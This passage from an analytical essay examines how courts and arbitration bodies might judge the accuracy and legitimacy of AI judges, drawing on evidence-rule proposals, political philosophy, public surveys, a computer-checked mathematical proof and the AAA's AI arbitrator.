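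In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances. It decided not to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

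The law professor Jeffrey Bellin prefers to extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin says no current rule squarely prevents such testimony. His version of the hearsay rule would cover it but still let courts admit some statements by AI systems.

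The committee's draft note on the redrafted rule is close to Durán's position. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party offering the result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But that party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system seldom errs. Under the note, courts should also consider whether the tests were done in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case at hand, which leaves each judge to solve the generality problem.

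A face-recognition program could meet this standard, because testers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. Hasday's majority-copying judge could meet it for the claim that most judges would dismiss a complaint, if enough judges voted on a sample of files. The standard would be hard to meet for the claim that a defendant is guilty, since error rates would have to come from the few cases that later evidence resolved. Human judges and juries would also find it hard to meet, but the law doesn't require them to prove their error rates before they decide a case. A machine could therefore fail to meet the standard and still be more accurate than the people who applied it.

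## When can people who dispute the verdicts agree on the process?

The two sides of a lawsuit seldom agree about who should win, but they may agree about how a judge should decide. Hasday's most general argument from process is based on this possibility. Suppose everyone concerned agrees that a certain process is more likely to produce accurate verdicts. If machines can follow that process and human judges can't, he argues, there is a case for calling the machines more accurate. This argument doesn't require an answer key or the jury theorem. Hasday concedes that no process has such agreement now, and he offers his panels of bargaining robot justices only as a candidate.

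The agreement has to cover the process as the machine carries it out. Nearly everyone would accept that a judge who reads the whole file decides more accurately than one who skims it. The overworked members of the Board of Immigration Appeals have little time to read everything, whereas a machine could. But suppose a careful human reader is right in 85% of appeals and a hurried one in 75%, while a machine that reads every page but understands less is right in 70%. The machine would then be less accurate than the hurried human, even though reading the whole file does make human judges more accurate.

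### Is agreement evidence?

People can agree on a bad process, as they did when medieval courts tested defendants with hot iron. Agreement is evidence that a process is reliable only if the people who agree would probably have objected to an unreliable one, which depends on whether they could notice its faults. Agreement among fifty lawyers who each tested a machine on cases they knew well is much better evidence than agreement among fifty who read the same brochure.

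Agreement is more informative when it comes from people with opposed interests. If insurers and the lawyers who sue them both accept a machine, it probably doesn't favour either side by much, because the other would have complained. But neither group has as much incentive to look for mistakes that affect both equally, so a machine that decided every hard case at random, without their knowledge, might satisfy them for years.

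Agreement can also make a procedure acceptable without being evidence that it is accurate, as with a coin toss. An advocate who wants to show that a machine is more accurate needs agreement based on evidence. One who only wants to give people a reason to obey the machine's verdicts may need less evidence, but has to say whose agreement counts.

### Whose objections count?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that any justification for giving someone authority over others must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and that this requirement also applies to the claim that the person in charge is more likely to be right.

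Estlund uses this requirement against proposals to give educated people more votes. Even if education improves political judgement, someone could reasonably suspect that educated people also share biases whose harm outweighs the benefit of their education. This suspicion counts as a qualified objection even if nobody proves it. He argues that democracy meets the requirement because people with any qualified point of view can accept that it tends to do better than a random choice. He doesn't rely on Condorcet's jury theorem for this, and titled one chapter "The Irrelevance of the Jury Theorem".

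A defendant could object to a machine judge in the same way. If the machine learned from arrest records, he might suspect that it had learned where the police patrol most heavily. On Estlund's view, the machine would lack authority over him until someone answered that suspicion in terms he could accept, even if it was more accurate than any human judge. Human judges have to meet the same requirement, and a defendant may have equally reasonable suspicions about them.

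Estlund's requirement is weaker than Hasday's in one respect. Hasday requires the people concerned to actually agree, so a guilty man could block a machine because it convicts the guilty. Estlund requires only that no qualified point of view could reject the justification, so a purely self-serving refusal needn't count.

It is hard to define who is qualified. An advocate could count only those who accept the machine's test results, which would make support unanimous by definition. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether a field accepts an expert's method, because even the practitioners of an unreliable method, such as astrology, accept it. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), Estlund pointed out that many groups, even a small religious sect, could each declare that only their own members' objections count. He concluded that a theory like his must include the claim that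 its standard for who is qualified is true. This position is consistent, but people whom the standard excludes will dispute it, so agreement is then needed on the standard itself.

For questions of accuracy, we could count anyone who can describe a test result that would change their mind, and that would be enough. This includes the defendant who worries about arrest records, because a test on cases from lightly policed districts could reassure him. It excludes people who would accept or reject the machine whatever the tests showed.

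### When nobody is sure what "better" means

People may trust a machine to pursue whatever goal they give it and still be unsure which goal is right. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) calls this uncertainty about what one ought to do "normative uncertainty". It can remain when all the facts are known, and it differs from disagreement because a judge who sits alone can feel it. Hercules is Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability.

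Cox challenges the argument that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Someone who builds a machine judge has to specify what makes a decision better. The usual approach is to choose the most plausible theory of what judges should do and program the machine to follow it. Cox uses two examples to show why this can be irrational.

Suppose we think one theory is 51% likely to be correct and its rival 49%. The first theory allows a ruling for either side, and the second allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the first theory may rule for the defendant, with a 49% chance of being wrong, even though a ruling for the plaintiff would be right under both theories.

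In the second example, we are at least 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, but under that theory ruling for the plaintiff is only a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a huge one as 20, the expected severity of the mistake is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if we rule for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 20 = 2 if we rule for the defendant, so the plaintiff should win. Cox warns that there may be no common scale for comparing mistakes across theories, which would make this calculation impossible, and that the problem has no general solution.

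Only the first example concerns accuracy. In the second, the recommended ruling has a 90% chance of being wrong, so a court that always reasoned this way could make more mistakes, though less serious ones, than a court that followed its favourite theory. Cox thinks we should ask how many cases to settle with one choice instead of asking about accuracy. The choice is like deciding whether to follow a meal plan or order each dish separately. Programming a machine settles thousands of cases at once. This suits self-driving cars, because there is no time for debate on the road, but a court's purpose may be to confront hard cases one by one. A new case can also reveal a consideration that changes our view of the theory itself.

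Her objection is strongest against a machine with a single fixed theory. Cox notes that engineers are working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives, and such a system could detect that both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff. Hasday's majority-copying judge might reproduce the caution of the judges it predicts, though Cox doubts that it would do so in a principled way. Letting judges reconsider the theory in each case also adds noise, because they will reach different conclusions.

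Cox also rejects the popular argument that human judges are preferable because they can explain themselves. Suppose a judge thinks the defendant probably has the better legal argument but rules for the plaintiff because wrongly ruling for the defendant would be far worse than wrongly ruling for the plaintiff. Her written opinion will probably present the plaintiff's argument as correct and leave out this calculation. Cox concludes that even honest judges who respond sensibly to uncertainty often don't give their full reasons.

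### Does the public think machine judges are fair?

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2023) asked ordinary people to read about legal proceedings and rate how fair they were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the litigant had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision.

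Participants rated human judges as fairer on the whole, a difference the researchers call a "human-AI fairness gap". A hearing and an understandable decision both made the AI judge seem fairer. In some comparisons, participants considered an AI proceeding with these features no less fair than a human one without them.

The participants' other answers suggest that the gap had more to do with doubts about whether the AI judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than with whether the litigant could speak or would be understood. This supports Hasday's view that many objections to machine judges are worries about accuracy. If so, good evidence of accuracy could make the machines more acceptable. However, people who dislike the idea of a robot judge may give it low marks on every question, so the answers can't firmly establish that these doubts caused the gap. The participants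 were also judging imaginary cases in which they had nothing to lose.

The participants had no record of the AI judges' mistakes to consult, so their doubts about accuracy are not evidence that the judges are inaccurate. If they had preferred the AI judges, that would not have been evidence of accuracy either.

A more recent survey, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Using AI may create trust, as the title suggests, but trust may also lead people to use it. Suppose 40 of 100 arbitrators trust AI from the start, and 30 of them begin using it, along with 10 of the other 60. Even if using it changes nobody's mind, 75% of users will trust it, compared with 17% of non-users.

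### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians have a process that meets both of Hasday's conditions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to finish. Yet the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

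Agreement came quickly partly because Lean has explicit rules for whether each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to decide whether an argument is persuasive. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that all Lean proofs must pass through a small program called the kernel. If the kernel works, people don't have to trust a proof's author, whether that is a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI system.

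The kernel can have faults, and AI models helped people find several in 2026. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking important proofs with several programs written by different people, in the hope that they won't share a fault. They could also prove that a checker works, which a court could not do with a panel of judges. Breitner had just created a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

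Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks using the files and instructions in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The full procedure needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the fastest checker took under four minutes on a large machine. Sutherland ran his checks with the help of an AI coding tool, but a sceptic can run them without it. Dozens of people reported that the code had compiled correctly for them too.

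People still had to make sure that the computer had proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on assessing such claims, shows how easily a statement can be written incorrectly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a short statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

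With other results, people can agree completely about the checker and still not know what it has shown. A recent computer-checked proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical papers, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

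Legal argument has no such set of rules. Two judges can accept the same precedents and testimony and draw different conclusions, and no kernel can determine which of them took a forbidden step. Lean checkers can also leave a question open. Two older ones did not assess Alpöge's proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, and this counted neither for nor against it. But a court can't leave a case undecided whenever the arguments on both sides fall short of proof.

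### An arbitrator that both sides must choose

Machines still rarely make binding decisions in law. Cox notes that a widely repeated story about Estonia developing a robot judge was false, and that Estonia's justice ministry denied it in 2022. One of the closest real examples comes from arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute hire a private decision-maker instead of going to court.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The cases must also be of low value and involve no complex questions of fact or law, according to *International Arbitration*, an alert from the law firm Akin Gump. If either party objects to the AI arbitrator, a human arbitrator handles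 the case in the usual way.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a system whose name is somewhat misleading, because a person makes the final decision. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

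The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, and its one-page description, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), promises "human validation by design". This means that the parties confirm the system's summaries and a human arbitrator approves its analysis. These safeguards are useful, since a builder will notice if the system has left out half of his claim, but they don't measure how often the draft awards are right.

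Even a record of how often arbitrators approved the drafts wouldn't measure this. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are right. One arbitrator corrects six of the ten wrong drafts but makes two right ones wrong, so 94 of the final awards are right. Another approves every draft, so 90 are right. The first arbitrator has the lower approval rate, 92% against 100%, but the more accurate awards.

On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% sooner. These savings give parties a reason to choose the system even if they think it is slightly less accurate. Suppose a subcontractor is rightly owed $40,000, and ordinary arbitration would cost it $5,000. A 40% saving would be $2,000, or 5% of the claim. The subcontractor would break even on average if the AI arbitrator were 5 percentage points less likely to award the money, and would come out ahead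 if the gap were smaller. Its consent therefore shows that the bargain is attractive but doesn't establish that the machine is more accurate.

The system has little public record so far. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short item on a website about consumer trends, reported in March that the system had handled its first official case. The association plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims.

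Consent may also not be enough in law. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a specialist who doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on. A Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors, such as invented citations. A human signature reassures the parties only if they believe the signer worked on the decision.

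### Agreeing before the dispute

The tests for Alpöge's proof existed before the proof did. The Xena post appeared eight days earlier, and Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could accuse the checkers of choosing criteria to suit the result. The experimenters at Ought set their pass marks only after seeing the results. A court testing a machine could have prosecutors and defence lawyers agree on the cases and the pass mark before anyone ran the machine.

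People can also agree on a process more easily if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Suppose one process makes ten mistakes in 100 contract disputes, five in favour of each side. Another makes eight, but seven of them favour the party bringing the claim. A company that is already defending a claim will prefer the first process, although the second is more accurate. Two companies that sign a contract and are equally likely to sue each other don't have that reason to prefer the first, and both would benefit from the process that makes fewer mistakes in enforcing their contract.

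This works only if the parties really don't know which side of a dispute they will be on. A lender knows that it will nearly always be the one claiming money from its customers, so it would gain from the second process at their expense. If the lender writes the arbitration clause and the customers sign without reading it, their agreement is poor evidence that the process is accurate. Even companies in equal positions might choose a cheap process over an accurate one if they expect only small disputes.

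People who agree to a process in advance should also be able to find its mistakes later. Cox mentions Tammy Dobbs, whose medical assistance was cut in half because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions. It took a lawsuit to uncover the error. Continued acceptance of a machine is better evidence that it works if the people it affects can see what information it used and challenge what it left out. Otherwise, they may not object only because they don't know where to look for errors.

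Criminal courts have the most trouble meeting these conditions. The prosecution always knows which side it will be on, and a defendant can't take his case elsewhere if he distrusts the judge. A legislature can choose the process before anyone is charged, but most voters never expect to stand trial. They may readily accept a machine that convicts more of the guilty, and pay too little attention to how many innocent people it also convicts.
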